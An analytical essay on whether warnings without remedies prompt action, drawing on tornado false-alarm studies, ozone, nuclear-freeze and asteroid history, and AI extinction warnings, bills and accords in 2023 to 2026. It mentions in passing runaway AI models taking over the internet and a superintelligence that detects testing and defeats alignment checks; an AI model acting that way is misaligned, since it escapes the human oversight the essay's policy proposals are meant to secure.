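About three quarters of the US National Weather Service's tornado warnings are not followed by a tornado. In *False Alarms, Tornado Warnings, and Tornado Casualties*, Simmons and Sutter (2009) examined American tornadoes from 1986 to 2004 and found that similar tornadoes killed and injured more people in areas where a larger share of past warnings had been false. Expected deaths were 12% to 29% higher where that share was one standard deviation higher, which is roughly the typical gap between an area and the average.

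Surveys give a more confusing picture:

- Ripberger and colleagues (2015), in *False Alarms and Missed Events*, found that people who thought the warnings were inaccurate trusted the Weather Service less. People with less trust were less likely to say they would take shelter.
- Trainor and colleagues (2015), in *Tornadoes, Social Science, and the False Alarm Effect*, found that people were less likely to protect themselves in counties with more false alarms, even though those counties' residents did not perceive more of them.
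- Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019), in *Cry Wolf Effect?*, surveyed 4,162 people in the southeastern states and found no link between a county's real rate of false alarms and whether people took protective action. People who thought false alarms were common were, if anything, more likely to take shelter.

Part of the disagreement probably comes from what the researchers measured. Simmons and Sutter counted deaths and injuries, which don't depend on anyone's memory, but areas with many false alarms may be more dangerous in ways their statistics missed. The surveys relied on what people said they had done or would do. Residents also don't know how common false alarms are in their county, so it is puzzling that the number could change their behaviour. Perhaps people respond to nights spent in the cellar for nothing without keeping count. On balance, false alarms seem able to reduce people's response,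 but less reliably than the fable of the boy who cried wolf suggests.

Ripberger and colleagues also included missed events, tornadoes that arrived without a warning, among the errors that damage trust. Forecasters who withhold a warning to protect their credibility can therefore still lose it if a tornado arrives.

### When the date passes

AI forecasts differ from tornado warnings in ways that could make the effect weaker or stronger. A tornado warning expires within an hour or so, while Coxon's warning about the end of the decade will take years to test. One agency issues tornado warnings, but hundreds of people issue warnings about AI, and listeners may not distinguish between them. If someone carelessly predicts a date and it passes without the event, more careful speakers who gave no date may also lose credibility.

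Failed forecasts about AI already affect how some people receive warnings about its risks. In 2016 Hinton said that people should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within about five years. Hospitals still employ radiologists, and critics cite the remark when Hinton talks about extinction. The forecast concerned one profession, so its failure shows only that he can be too confident about timing. Kommersant's *Politico* (2026) reports a more relevant case, a fear expressed by Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of runaway AI models could be able to take over the whole internet. If nothing like that has happened by late 2027, many people will count it as a false alarm, even though he said only that it could happen.

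How much credibility a forecaster should lose depends on how confident they were. Suppose a listener thinks it equally likely that a forecaster is reliable or an alarmist. When a reliable forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster, disaster follows 10% of the time, while an alarmist's disasters never happen. If the date passes quietly, the chance that the forecaster is reliable falls only from 50% to

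0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 1) = 47%.

If the forecaster had said 95%, confidence in the forecast would fall to 0.05 ÷ (0.05 + 1), or about 5%. A decade without disaster would therefore only slightly reduce confidence in Hubinger's estimate of more than 10% within a decade, provided he didn't mean a number far higher than 10%. A near-certain forecast for a particular year would lose most of its credibility if that year passed without disaster. Yudkowsky and Soares avoid this problem because their conditional forecast has no date, but a sceptic can complain that no date will ever count against them.

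Few listeners do this arithmetic, and many will remember the disaster and forget the percentage. According to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026), a 10% chance of doom can be shorthand inside an AI company for great uncertainty about a new technology, but to most other people it sounds like an intolerable danger, because they would never board a plane with those odds. If they later recall only that a researcher said AI would kill everyone, his credibility will suffer as if he had made a confident forecast. People may also dismiss his warning as a false alarm when nothing happened because someone acted on it, as they did with some of the programmers who warned about Y2K.

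A warning can also damage credibility on the day it appears. *Congress gripped by AI panic after doomsday warnings* (Solender, 2026) quotes an anonymous senior Democrat on a House committee who said of Coxon, "I think he's wrong," and added that people who make such extreme predictions usually undermine their credibility. The lawmaker found the claim too extreme to believe before any predicted date had passed, so this was not a false-alarm effect. This is one person's view, and dozens of other members of Congress responded to the same warnings by calling for urgent action. Even this sceptic thought Congress needed a better grip on AI and supported a special committee to study it.

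### Do AI companies profit from the alarm?

Critics who call the companies' warnings advertising say that talk of extinction makes the technology sound powerful to investors. Some add that fear helps companies get the rules they want. In May 2023 Sam Altman told the US Senate that the government should license the most capable AI systems. A large company can afford the lawyers needed for a licence more easily than a small rival can. In October 2023 the computer scientist Andrew Ng argued that some large technology companies were spreading fear of extinction to avoid competing with freely available models.

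*Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk* (2025) tests the advertising charge as part of the distraction claim, in which talk of extinction increases hype and investment, and these draw attention away from present harms. The paper offers the simpler explanation that ChatGPT caused the surge in investment, which then made more people worry about extinction. That fits the timing, since ChatGPT appeared six months before the 22-word statement, but it doesn't rule out that the warnings then attracted some further money. The paper also questions whether extra investment would necessarily distract from present harms, because companies worry a good deal about harms that could damage their brands.

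The paper concedes more on favourable rules, accepting that executives who resist regulation while promoting self-regulation could distract people from present harms. But it finds little sign that OpenAI used talk of extinction as a distraction, because the company's restrictive agreements discouraged staff from discussing harms of any kind.

OpenAI opposed SB 1047, the California AI safety bill, and argued that such rules should come from the federal government. This complicates the idea that AI companies warned about risk because they wanted regulation. If OpenAI's warnings had been a bid for regulation in general, it should have welcomed the bill. But its opposition is also consistent with seeking only rules that favoured it.

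The companies' more recent proposals to slow down together raise the same suspicion. Kommersant points out that if OpenAI, Google and Anthropic agreed to slow development, the agreement could look like collusion and break American antitrust law. Such an agreement could make the world safer and also save each company the cost of racing the others, so the benefit to the companies doesn't show that they are insincere. But that benefit is a good reason for someone outside the industry to supervise any agreement.

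Hinton replied to Ng that he had left Google so that he could speak freely about the danger. Coxon left unvested stock behind at Anthropic. Leaving does not prove that either man was right about AI, and a dramatic resignation can bring fame, but the charge of selling a product fits them badly. It also fits Yudkowsky badly, because he was warning about superintelligence long before companies were selling chatbots, and he wants governments to shut the leading projects down. His organisation does depend on donors who share his fears, which gives him a smaller interest of the same kind.

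What executives give up is better evidence of their concern about AI risk than what they say. Kommersant reports that Altman said OpenAI would not sell shares to the public in 2026 because of safety questions. If that was the real reason, the company gave something up over safety, though outsiders can't easily tell safety concerns from ordinary doubts about the timing of a sale.

Much of the public seems to distrust AI executives but still worry about the danger of AI. In Quinnipiac's poll, 74% of Americans had little or no trust in the leaders of AI companies, and 73% were concerned that AI could threaten human survival, so at least 47% held both views. Some of them may be worried partly because they don't trust those leaders.

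## Ozone, nuclear war and asteroids, where the warning came before the remedy

Most Americans now tell pollsters that AI might threaten humanity, but a warning can lead to a remedy without majority support. It may be enough for the warning to reach a few chemists, or a senator who chairs a committee.

### How a warning can lead to a remedy it does not contain

A warning can most directly lead to a remedy by recruiting people to look for one. Suppose a danger is thirty years off and each year of research has a 5% chance of producing a remedy. Researchers who start at once have a 79% chance of finding it in time, while those who wait until the last ten years have a 40% chance. The person giving the warning needs some reason to think the research could succeed, but doesn't need to know what the researchers will find.

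*There's no fire alarm for artificial general intelligence* (Yudkowsky, 2017) answered people who thought it was too early to work on alignment. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do nearly any mental task as well as a person. Yudkowsky borrowed an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell, in which astronomers spot an alien spaceship due to land in thirty years and people start thinking about it that day. He argued that anyone who could think of nothing useful to do should be more alarmed, and should spend two timed hours trying to come up with something. He also listed papers describing work people could already do. Dario Amodei and Chris Olah, who helped write one of those papers, later helped found Anthropic, so recruiting researchers can also add to the race to build AGI.

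A warning can also put a problem on the political agenda before anyone has a policy for it. In *Agendas, Alternatives, and Public Policies* (1984), the political scientist John Kingdon used interviews with people who worked on American health and transport policy to explain why governments take up some issues and ignore others. He described three streams that mostly run separately. In the problem stream, people notice that something is wrong, often because of a disaster or a worrying statistic. In the policy stream, specialists work on proposals, sometimes for years before anyone asks for them. The politics stream consists of elections, changes of government and shifts in the public mood. A new law becomes likely when somebody joins all three during a short period he called a policy window.

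His theory is only partly encouraging for people who warn without offering a remedy. Specialists elsewhere may already have a proposal, or the warning may prompt them to write one. But officials soon turn to other matters if nobody offers them something workable, and the next window may be years away. A warning that comes well before the window gives specialists time to prepare a proposal. If the warning itself opens the window, as Coxon's post may have done in Congress, somebody needs to have a proposal ready by then.

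A warning can also show worried people that others share their worry, which matters because people often hide it when nobody around them looks worried.

### The smoke-filled room

In an experiment reported in *Group Inhibition of Bystander Intervention in Emergencies*, Latané and Darley (1968) asked students to fill in a questionnaire and then piped smoke into the room through a vent.

| Who was in the room | How often somebody reported the smoke |
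|---|---|
| One student | 75% |
| One student and two actors who ignored the smoke | 10% |
| Three students | 3 of 8 groups |

If each student in a group of three had acted as they would have alone, somebody would have reported the smoke in about 98% of the groups (1 − 0.25³), but somebody did in only 38%. Although there were only eight groups, a gap this wide is unlikely to be due to chance. In the five groups that did nothing, the students stayed even when the smoke made them cough.

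Yudkowsky thinks the students were afraid of looking foolish. Each tries to look calm while checking how the others react, and sees only other people trying to look calm. In a reply to his essay, Katja Grace (2021), who studies forecasts about AI, says Latané and Darley preferred a slightly different explanation, that people who see others relaxing conclude the smoke is harmless. Embarrassed students would need to learn that others are worried too, whereas students who think the smoke is harmless would need evidence that it isn't. A public statement signed by hundreds of experts can show that others are worried and provide some evidence of danger. It also gives readers a respectable reason to bring the subject up.

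Bystanders do not always behave like these students. *Bystanders' Intention to Intervene in a Street Harassment Scenario* (2026) cites a meta-analysis in which the presence of other people made less difference when the situation seemed dangerous. The podcast Skeptoid describes a study of video recordings of public conflicts in three places, where at least one bystander stepped in about 90% of the time, and more often when there were many bystanders. This is easier to reconcile with the smoke experiment than it seems, because if 20 bystanders each have only an 11% chance of stepping in, at least one will do so 90% of the time. But one person is enough to break up a fight or report smoke, while negotiating a treaty takes many people, so the reluctance of the other 19 matters much more for AI.

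### Waiting for a fire alarm

Yudkowsky points out that a fire alarm is weaker evidence of a fire than smoke from under a door, since most alarms are false. He thinks people leave the building anyway because the alarm creates common knowledge that leaving is acceptable, so nobody will look cowardly for doing it.

He argued that no such alarm would ever sound for AGI, because people could explain away each advance. When a computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, they could say that chess had turned out to be easier than it looked. Experts would be little help, because a technology can seem decades away to the people about to build it. Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. In 1939 Enrico Fermi was 90% confident that uranium could not sustain a chain reaction, three years before he oversaw the first one. Yudkowsky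 also describes asking a panel of leading AI researchers to name the least impressive thing they were very confident AI could not do within two years. After a silence, two offered tentative answers. He concluded that anyone who waited for an unmistakable sign would act too late.

Grace agreed with about half of the essay but thought it was wrong about fire alarms. In a filmed rerun of the smoke experiment, people sitting with calm actors stayed in the room even though an alarm was also ringing. In another filmed test, people who heard an alarm waited for someone to tell them what to do, and readily obeyed a person in a vest. She suspects that alarms help mostly by waking people who have not noticed the fire, and by showing that an authority will be annoyed if they stay. Groups usually respond to danger in small steps. One person asks whether anyone else can smell something, another sniffs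 the air, and a third gets up to look. On her account, people became concerned about climate change, the ozone layer and genetic engineering in much the same way, without any single alarm.

A commenter on the LessWrong version of Grace's essay, *Beyond fire alarms*, replied that alarms may well be rare, but that this is bad news because it means nobody has set up a way of creating common knowledge. The essay partly answers this by pointing out that people build fire alarms. Someone who writes an evacuation rule years in advance doesn't look frightened, and the people who later follow it don't either. An AI company or a government could do the same by writing down now which test results would make it stop.

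Events since 2017 fit parts of both essays. Experts still dispute how close the danger is, as Yudkowsky expected. But worry has spread from a few specialists to executives, senators and most of the public. That looks more like the small steps Grace described than like people being too embarrassed to act.

A fire alarm also helps because everyone who hears it knows the remedy. When Grace considers whether Hiroshima was a fire alarm for nuclear weapons, she finds it unclear what evacuating would have meant. Common knowledge that AI is dangerous would make it easier for people to say so aloud, but they would still have to agree on a remedy.

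### Ozone

In June 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned in *Nature* that chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs) could destroy ozone in the stratosphere, where it shields life from ultraviolet light. Manufacturers used CFCs in spray cans, refrigerators and foam because they hardly react with anything. For the same reason, nothing removes them from the lower atmosphere, so they drift upwards until ultraviolet light splits off their chlorine atoms. A chlorine atom takes an oxygen atom from an ozone molecule, releases it and then reacts with another, so one chlorine atom can destroy many thousands of ozone molecules.

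The paper recommended no action, but its chemistry implied that the remedy was to stop releasing CFCs. Within months Molina and Rowland were publicly calling for a ban. Spray cans accounted for more than half of American CFC use, and manufacturers could already replace the gas with cheap hydrocarbons or a hand pump. No comparable substitute was ready for refrigerators and air conditioners, whose makers had adopted CFCs partly because older refrigerants were poisonous or flammable.

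Many Americans stopped buying aerosol sprays, and in 1978 the United States banned CFCs in most of them. The warning clearly prompted these changes, because nobody had yet measured damage to the ozone layer from CFCs. Grace, who says she took only a quick look at this history, regards a 1976 National Academy of Sciences report as the closest thing to a fire alarm, because it backed the theory that CFCs deplete ozone and national bans followed. But she adds that a smaller group must already have been worried for the Academy to investigate.

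Then progress stalled. DuPont, the largest producer, had begun looking for substitutes, but dropped most of the work around 1980, when new regulation seemed unlikely and the substitutes would have cost more. Scientists kept changing their estimates of how much ozone would eventually disappear, from about 7% in 1976 to 16.5% in 1979 and only 2% to 4% in 1984. In 1985 British scientists reported that springtime ozone above their Antarctic station had fallen by about a third, which nobody had predicted. Two years later, before scientists had settled what caused the Antarctic hole, 24 countries and the European Community signed the Montreal Protocol and promised to halve their use of CFCs by the end of the century. Governments later tightened the treaty to a complete phase-out, and chemical companies, now sure of a market, brought out the substitutes.

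So the 1974 warning led to the substitutes indirectly, by making regulation likely enough for companies to invest in them. The ozone hole, people's fear of skin cancer, and American producers' preference for a treaty over rules that would bind them alone also contributed a good deal.

As with CFCs, the warnings about superintelligence rest on theory, a few companies make the product, and anyone who accepts the theory can see that stopping would prevent the harm. But a company that gave up CFCs could go on selling deodorant, while an AI company that gave up superintelligence would have nothing as promising to offer investors. Governments could also start with an ozone treaty that was too weak and strengthen it as new measurements came in, because ozone thins over years and can recover. If Yudkowsky is right that humanity must get superintelligence right on the first critical try, a weak AI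 treaty might fail before anyone could strengthen it.

### Nuclear war

The campaign for a nuclear freeze had a remedy from the start. In 1980 the American arms-control researcher Randall Forsberg proposed that the United States and the Soviet Union both stop testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons, and that each verify that the other had stopped. In June 1982 about a million people demonstrated in New York. The proposal was simple enough to put to a popular vote, and that November voters approved a freeze in eight of the nine states that held referendums on it. The House of Representatives passed a non-binding freeze resolution in May 1983. President Reagan opposed a freeze, the Senate rejected one on 31 October, and the two countries never adopted one. In Kingdon's terms, the campaigners had a problem and a policy, but not the political conditions to get the policy adopted.

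*The Day After*, which ABC broadcast three weeks later, was much closer to a warning without a remedy. The film follows people in and around Lawrence, Kansas, before and after a nuclear attack, and about 100 million Americans watched it. A closing caption expresses hope that nations will "find the means to avert the fateful day", but does not suggest any.

Trippenbach and colleagues treat the film as a success that changed both public opinion and policy, but the evidence about opinion is weaker than that suggests. *Before and After The Day After* (William Adams and colleagues, 1986) compared Americans' poll responses from before and after the broadcast and found little change in their views on nuclear policy. Most Americans already favoured a freeze, and nearly everyone already knew that nuclear war would be terrible. Viewers also heard a rival remedy as soon as the film ended, when George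 Shultz, the secretary of state, defended the government's policy on the same channel. The polls could have missed subtler effects, such as a few thousand viewers joining a campaign.

The claim about the film's effect on policy depends largely on Reagan's reaction to it. He watched it at Camp David on 10 October and wrote in his diary that it "left me greatly depressed". He concluded that the country must do all it could to have a deterrent and to see that there was never a nuclear war. But having a deterrent was already his policy, and new American missiles began arriving in West Germany within days of the broadcast.

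Four years later Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev signed a treaty abolishing ground-launched intermediate-range missiles. The film's director, Nicholas Meyer, has since dismissed as a myth the popular story that Reagan then sent him a telegram giving the film some of the credit. Reagan had proposed getting rid of intermediate-range missiles in 1981, two years before he saw the film, and he had disliked nuclear weapons for much longer. He also learned that a NATO exercise in November 1983 had frightened Soviet leaders, and Gorbachev, who came to power in 1985, wanted a deal. The film may have strengthened Reagan's wish for one, but it probably deserves at most a small share of the credit.

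A ban on superintelligence would face some of the same difficulties as the freeze, because two rival governments would each have to limit something valuable and check that the other was not cheating. But Trippenbach and colleagues point out that people in 1983 had seen pictures of Hiroshima, and millions remembered the bombing of their own cities, whereas nobody has seen a superintelligence kill anyone. More people therefore remain to be convinced of the danger of AI than of nuclear war when *The Day After* aired.

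But the freeze failed even though nearly everyone believed in the danger. That is discouraging for Yudkowsky and Soares, who think disbelief is the main obstacle to a ban. They could reply that American and Soviet leaders did avoid starting a nuclear war, and that building a superintelligence is more like starting a war than adding missiles if it would itself be fatal. But many people in the AI companies expect to survive building their next model, just as Reagan could expect to survive adding missiles.

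### Asteroids

Astronomers set out to find dangerous asteroids before anyone had a way to stop one. Interest grew after 1980, when the physicist Luis Alvarez and his colleagues argued that an impact had wiped out the dinosaurs. *Defending the Earth Against Asteroids* (Morrison, 2005) describes what followed. Morrison chaired the study that Congress requested and NASA completed in 1992, which proposed a search for the largest asteroids near the Earth. In 1994 fragments of a comet hit Jupiter, and Congress asked for a second study. In 1998 NASA adopted the goal of finding 90% of the nearby asteroids more than a kilometre wide within ten years. When Morrison wrote, nobody had the technology to deflect an asteroid, and research on deflection had received essentially no money.

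The search made sense anyway because deflection looked possible in principle. The Earth moves fast enough along its orbit that an asteroid will miss it by arriving about eight minutes early or late, and with decades of notice even a gentle push could change the asteroid's timing by that much. The search was also useful in itself. By about 2004 astronomers had found nearly 60% of the roughly 1,100 asteroids above a kilometre, and all of those above five kilometres, the size that might cause extinction. None was on course to hit the Earth in the next century. Large comets remained a small risk, but for about $3 million a year NASA had shown that an asteroid would not cause Sommer's unstoppable impact any time soon.

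NASA first tested the remedy on 26 September 2022, when it crashed its DART spacecraft into Dimorphos, an asteroid about 160 metres wide that circles a larger one and posed no threat to the Earth. The collision shortened Dimorphos's orbit, which had taken just under twelve hours, by about 32 minutes, and engineers would have counted a change of 73 seconds as a success. Sommer had recommended a demonstration of this kind for its calming effect, whether or not the defence worked.

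The warnings were the main reason for the search, since scientific curiosity alone would hardly have led NASA to set a target for counting large asteroids. They contributed less to DART, which came thirty years after the 1992 study. By then spacecraft had visited several asteroids for research, and in 2013 a much smaller rock had exploded over the Russian city of Chelyabinsk and injured more than a thousand people.

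The Chelyabinsk meteor, the comet impact on Jupiter and the ozone hole over Antarctica were all striking events that came after years of warnings, when specialists already had an explanation or a proposal. The break-in at Hugging Face could play a similar role for AI, but only if somebody has a workable proposal ready.

Alignment is in roughly the state that deflection was in before DART. Many experts think a solution is possible, but nobody has demonstrated one for superintelligence. However, companies make money by developing AI, while no company profits from making an asteroid impact more likely. Dimorphos also obeys the same physics as a more dangerous asteroid, so engineers could learn from hitting it. An alignment method that works on today's models might fail on a superintelligence that detected that it was being tested. Astronomers also had plenty of time. Morrison says that impacts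 that could cause a global disaster happen once or twice in a million years, so the chance of one during those thirty years was at most about 0.006%. Coxon thinks AI could kill everyone by the end of this decade.

### A British report that changed little

People remember the warnings that led to action, so the famous cases make warnings look more effective than they are. A less successful warning about asteroids came in 2000, when a task force set up by the British government reported on the hazard and made 14 recommendations. When Morrison wrote his article, Britain had fully carried out only one of them, a national centre to educate the public about asteroids. The United Nations, the Council of Europe and the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development had also discussed the subject but taken no concrete action.

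The task force had offered a remedy, so the lack of one does not explain the response. A likelier explanation is that the United States was already searching for asteroids, and a search protects every country, including those that don't help pay for it. Morrison adds that public support is hard to sustain when astronomers know of no particular asteroid heading for Earth. In his view, newspaper scares that collapse within a day or two may keep people interested, but may also convince them that astronomers are crying wolf.

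Governments and companies have an even stronger reason to leave AI restraint to others. Britain lost nothing when it let NASA search for asteroids, but a company that slows down alone may lose its customers to a rival. The negotiators in Montreal faced a similar problem, because a country outside the treaty could have kept making CFCs and selling them to everyone else. They therefore restricted trade in CFCs with countries that did not join. An AI treaty would need an equivalent restriction, most obviously on supplying advanced chips to countries that stay out.

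## What followed the AI warnings of 2023 to 2026

More than three years after the first big open letters about AI, governments have agreed on nothing like the Montreal Protocol. They have held summits, opened institutes, drafted many bills and passed a few laws. Some of the warnings that came before these steps named a remedy and others did not. The two kinds can be compared, but only loosely, because there have been only about half a dozen prominent warnings and other events were pushing governments in the same direction.

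### Two letters in 2023

The Future of Life Institute proposed a specific remedy in its letter of March 2023. It asked every AI laboratory to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4, then OpenAI's newest model, for at least six months, and asked governments to impose a moratorium if the laboratories would not stop. No laboratory agreed to the pause and no government imposed one. Elon Musk, who signed the letter, had registered a new AI company, xAI, about two weeks before it was published. In April Altman said that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and would not for some time, but he also criticised the letter, so OpenAI was probably following its own schedule rather than making a concession.

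The letter also contained smaller requests, including government tracking of very large training runs, outside audits and public money for safety research. Some of these fared better. In October 2023 President Biden issued a binding order that required developers to report training runs above 10²⁶ operations and share the results of their safety tests. President Trump revoked it on his first day back in office in January 2025. Biden's officials had their own reasons for the order, and it's hard to say whether the letter made any difference.

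The 22-word statement of May 2023 named no measures, yet governments seemed to respond quickly. Rishi Sunak, then the British prime minister, said the next day that his government was looking at the risk very carefully, and a week later he announced that Britain would host a summit on AI safety. Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, read the statement to the European Parliament in September. At the summit, held at Bletchley Park in November, 28 countries, including China and the United States, and the European Union signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause "serious, even catastrophic, harm". Britain and the United States also announced safety institutes, government bodies that test advanced models.

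Britain had begun to act on AI before the May 2023 statement on extinction risk, which weakens what would otherwise be one of the strongest examples for people who defend warnings without a remedy. It promised £100 million in April 2023 for the taskforce that later became its AI institute, and Sunak met the heads of OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic six days before they signed the statement. The statement may have made a summit easier to justify to the public, but it cannot have led to the taskforce.

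Much of the urgency then faded. The Bletchley declaration was not binding, and the institutes had no power to stop a company from releasing a model. At the follow-up summit in Paris in February 2025, the United States and Britain declined to sign the declaration, and by the end of that year both institutes had dropped "safety" from their names. After the 2026 elections, Rob Wiblin, who hosts a podcast for the careers charity 80,000 Hours and favours strict rules, was still asking Congress to fund the American institute properly.

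### How a bare warning reached a statute book

The European Union's AI Act legally requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to assess and reduce severe risks. The 22-word statement did not start the act, which the Commission had proposed in 2021. On 11 May 2023, nearly three weeks before the statement, committees of the European Parliament voted to add rules for large models. The release of ChatGPT better explains the timing of those rules.

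The influence of the warnings is easier to trace in California. In 2024 the lobbying arm of the Center for AI Safety, which had published the 22-word statement, co-sponsored SB 1047, which the governor vetoed. The bill's author, State Senator Scott Wiener, then wrote a milder bill, SB 53, drawing on the work of experts the governor had convened after the veto. The governor signed it in September 2025. It requires the largest developers to publish how they manage catastrophic risks and to report serious incidents to the state, and it protects employees who raise concerns.

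So one of the groups behind the best-known warning without a remedy contributed to a binding law, but only after it helped write a remedy. The law is modest, because a company that discloses its plans and reports its accidents can keep building towards superintelligence. New York and Illinois also have frontier safety laws, according to *11 AI Bills Cleared Committee this Summer* (Saxena, 2026).

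### From a ban to a slower pace

In October 2025 the Future of Life Institute published a one-sentence statement calling for a prohibition on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it could be done safely and the public strongly supported it. This was a much larger request than a six-month pause. The signatories included Geoffrey Hinton, Prince Harry and Steve Bannon, a former adviser to Trump. The statement did not specify who should enforce the prohibition. No government has imposed one, though a bill in Congress took up the idea eleven months after the statement.

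The title of a July 2026 letter, *Pacing the Frontier*, expressed a milder idea, and the phrase caught on. Dario Amodei used nearly the same words as the title of an essay in September, and after the elections Wiblin used them as an ordinary name for slowing AI development. In late August, OpenAI, Anthropic, Microsoft, Amazon and more than 100 other technology companies signed another letter. TheWrap's *Ex-Anthropic Employee Warns AI 'Could Kill Us All'* (2026) describes it as a call for collective action to prepare the world for superintelligence. Signing such a call does not commit a company to stop building superintelligence.

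These letters matter for judging what happened next, because they show that the industry was already talking about restraint before Jacob Coxon resigned.

### Coxon's post

Coxon was a 27-year-old British mathematician. Hindustan Times' *The Anonymous Math Geek Who Quit Anthropic* reports that he barely had an online footprint and was not a major figure even among people who worry about AI safety. He had worked on pretraining, the stage in which a model learns from huge amounts of data, for three years, mostly at OpenAI and for the last few months at Anthropic. He posted his warning on X on 8 September 2026.

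The Anthropic researcher's warning spread very quickly. International Business Times Australia's *Lawmakers Demand Action After Anthropic Researcher Warns AI Could Cause Extinction* (2026) reports nearly 76 million views within hours. ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Researcher Resigns With Warning About Dangers of AI Development* (2026) says the posts reached more than 100 million people overnight, but this is probably also a count of views, which can include several from the same person.

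Other insiders had said before that AI might kill everyone. Coxon added that the people building AI believed this too, and that many executives and senior researchers chose sensible-sounding words for the press but told him in private that they were afraid. Outsiders could not check this, but two of his colleagues confirmed it in public while still working at Anthropic. One of them, Evan Hubinger, also said that he thought the risk from present models was low, and that he was worried about superintelligence arising once AI systems improve themselves. The other was Samuel Marks, who leads research on supervising AI systems that may become more capable than their supervisors. Marks wrote that more senior employees tended to be more concerned, and that many staff "desperately want to slow down".

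Coxon's post and the replies showed researchers and everyone else that many AI developers were worried, much as if people in the smoke experiment had told each other they were worried about the smoke. This is evidence of what AI developers believe, but it adds much less to the evidence that they are right.

Coxon suggested very little that ordinary people could do. CBS News' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon warns AI could grow "smart enough to kill"* (2026) links to an interview in which, according to its title, he says "prepping" won't help in an AI takeover. He also told the *Wall Street Journal* that things could be out of control by the end of 2027.

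Hindustan Times reports that Coxon decided to leave on his own, then asked friends and people in AI safety for advice, and that researchers at nonprofits quickly amplified what he wrote. Some of these nonprofits have funders connected to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most useful ways of doing good. Supporters of faster AI development called Coxon's exit part of a coordinated plot to win regulations that favour the biggest companies. Asking allies to share a post is ordinary campaigning, but it means the post's success was not due to its wording alone. Jensen Huang, the head of the chip company Nvidia, said he admired Coxon's courage but called predictions of armageddon irresponsible. Amodei said he agreed with Coxon more than he disagreed.

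### What Congress said and what it did

Members of both parties responded within days. Ted Cruz, a Republican senator, said on television that he had read the whole thread and found it highly concerning. Anna Paulina Luna, a Republican in the House, wanted a special session on AI. Ted Lieu, a Democrat, called the post "exhibit number 739" in favour of a bill he had already introduced.

Lieu's bill, the AI Kill Switch Act, would require developers to keep the ability to slow down or shut off their most powerful systems. Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) reports that the bill covers systems that cost more than $100 million in computing to train and earned at least $500 million in the previous year. Companies would have to report serious incidents within 15 days. The Department of Homeland Security could then order a shutdown, and a company that defied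 the order would risk a penalty of $20 million a day.

Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar went much further. Their bill would permanently ban superintelligence and pause development of the most advanced AI until a new federal department had written safety rules, according to the Los Angeles Times' *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence* (2026). Violators could go to prison for up to 20 years. According to MeriTalk's *Sen. Sanders Introduces Bill to Ban Superintelligent AI* (2026), a court could also dissolve an offending company, and the United States would have to seek international agreements to stop others from building superintelligence. Several employees of AI companies endorsed the bill, including a safety researcher at OpenAI and an engineer at Google DeepMind.

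Senator Ruben Gallego proposed a third response, a bipartisan select committee on AI. It would let Congress work on a remedy without choosing one yet.

None of these proposals had become law by early December. The table also includes two older bills that lawmakers were considering at the same time.

| Proposal | When it became public | Latest reported position |
|---|---|---|
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act | May 2025 | In a House committee, which had not taken it up by 26 November |
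| FRONTIER Act (transparency, incident reports, outside checks) | Draft on 4 June 2026, bill on 23 July | In a House committee; one sponsor outlined changes on 19 November |
| AI Kill Switch Act | 23 July 2026 | In a House committee on 26 November |
| Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act | 23 September 2026 | Still a proposal on 4 December |
| Select committee on AI | September 2026 | No decision by 4 December |

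Any bill that has not passed when the new Congress meets on 3 January 2027 will lapse, and its sponsors will have to reintroduce it. Lieu hoped to pass his before then. He may have more influence in the new Congress, because House Democrats chose him in November for their fourth-highest post.

The people who could have brought a bill to a vote in September showed little urgency. Solender reported that the House had only four more working days before the elections, and that its Republican speaker, Mike Johnson, planned to spend some of them on a narrow bill about data centres. Johnson said that rules were needed but that the country must not lose its edge over China. Hakeem Jeffries, the Democratic minority leader, had not decided whether he wanted a select committee. Two days later he called for urgent action in an ABC News interview, *House Democratic Leader Jeffries calls on lawmakers to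 'act urgently' on AI* (2026), but a minority leader cannot set the House's agenda. Many Democrats spoke of AI as something to take up in 2027.

Local politicians also acted. The Straits Times' *Ex-Anthropic researcher Jacob Coxon to appear at New York City hearing* (2026) reports that the speaker of the City Council asked Coxon to testify on 5 October, alongside representatives of AI companies, while the council considered its own package of AI bills. A city can regulate how its agencies and businesses use AI, but it is unlikely to be able to stop a superintelligence.

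### Amodei's essay and the White House accord

Amodei published *We Must Pace the Frontier* on 12 September, four days after Coxon's post. Unlike Coxon, he set out his remedy in steps. Outside evaluators would work inside AI companies, the companies would coordinate how fast they advance, and governments would cooperate internationally. Anthropic committed to the first step without waiting for anyone else. Altman agreed that the industry should slow down and said OpenAI would match the commitment.

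The first step was the easiest because a company can admit evaluators by itself and continue to train models while they watch. The second depends on rivals, and the third on governments that were not interested. Trump said that the only guardrail the country needed was a strong and smart president, and China dismissed the American executives' concerns as "fearmongering". Common Dreams' *Sanders, Casar Unveil Bill to Ban AI Superintelligence* quotes Trump's speech to the United Nations on 22 September, in which he said of superintelligence, "We're going to encourage it, not rein it in."

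A week later Trump signed an accord on AI safety with the heads of OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI. Its official title refers to "Super Intelligence", but Trump had told the United Nations that his government would use that term for AI in general, because "artificial" made the intelligence sound fake. The title therefore doesn't show that the accord was a response to the warnings. Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026) says the accord is voluntary and consists largely of measures such as having internal and external auditors assess safety. The accord left room for later regulation.

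The auditors resemble Amodei's first step, so a warning with a detailed remedy may have led to part of that remedy within three weeks. However, the companies had already offered to do that part, and the accord gives nobody the power to punish a company that stops.

### The November elections

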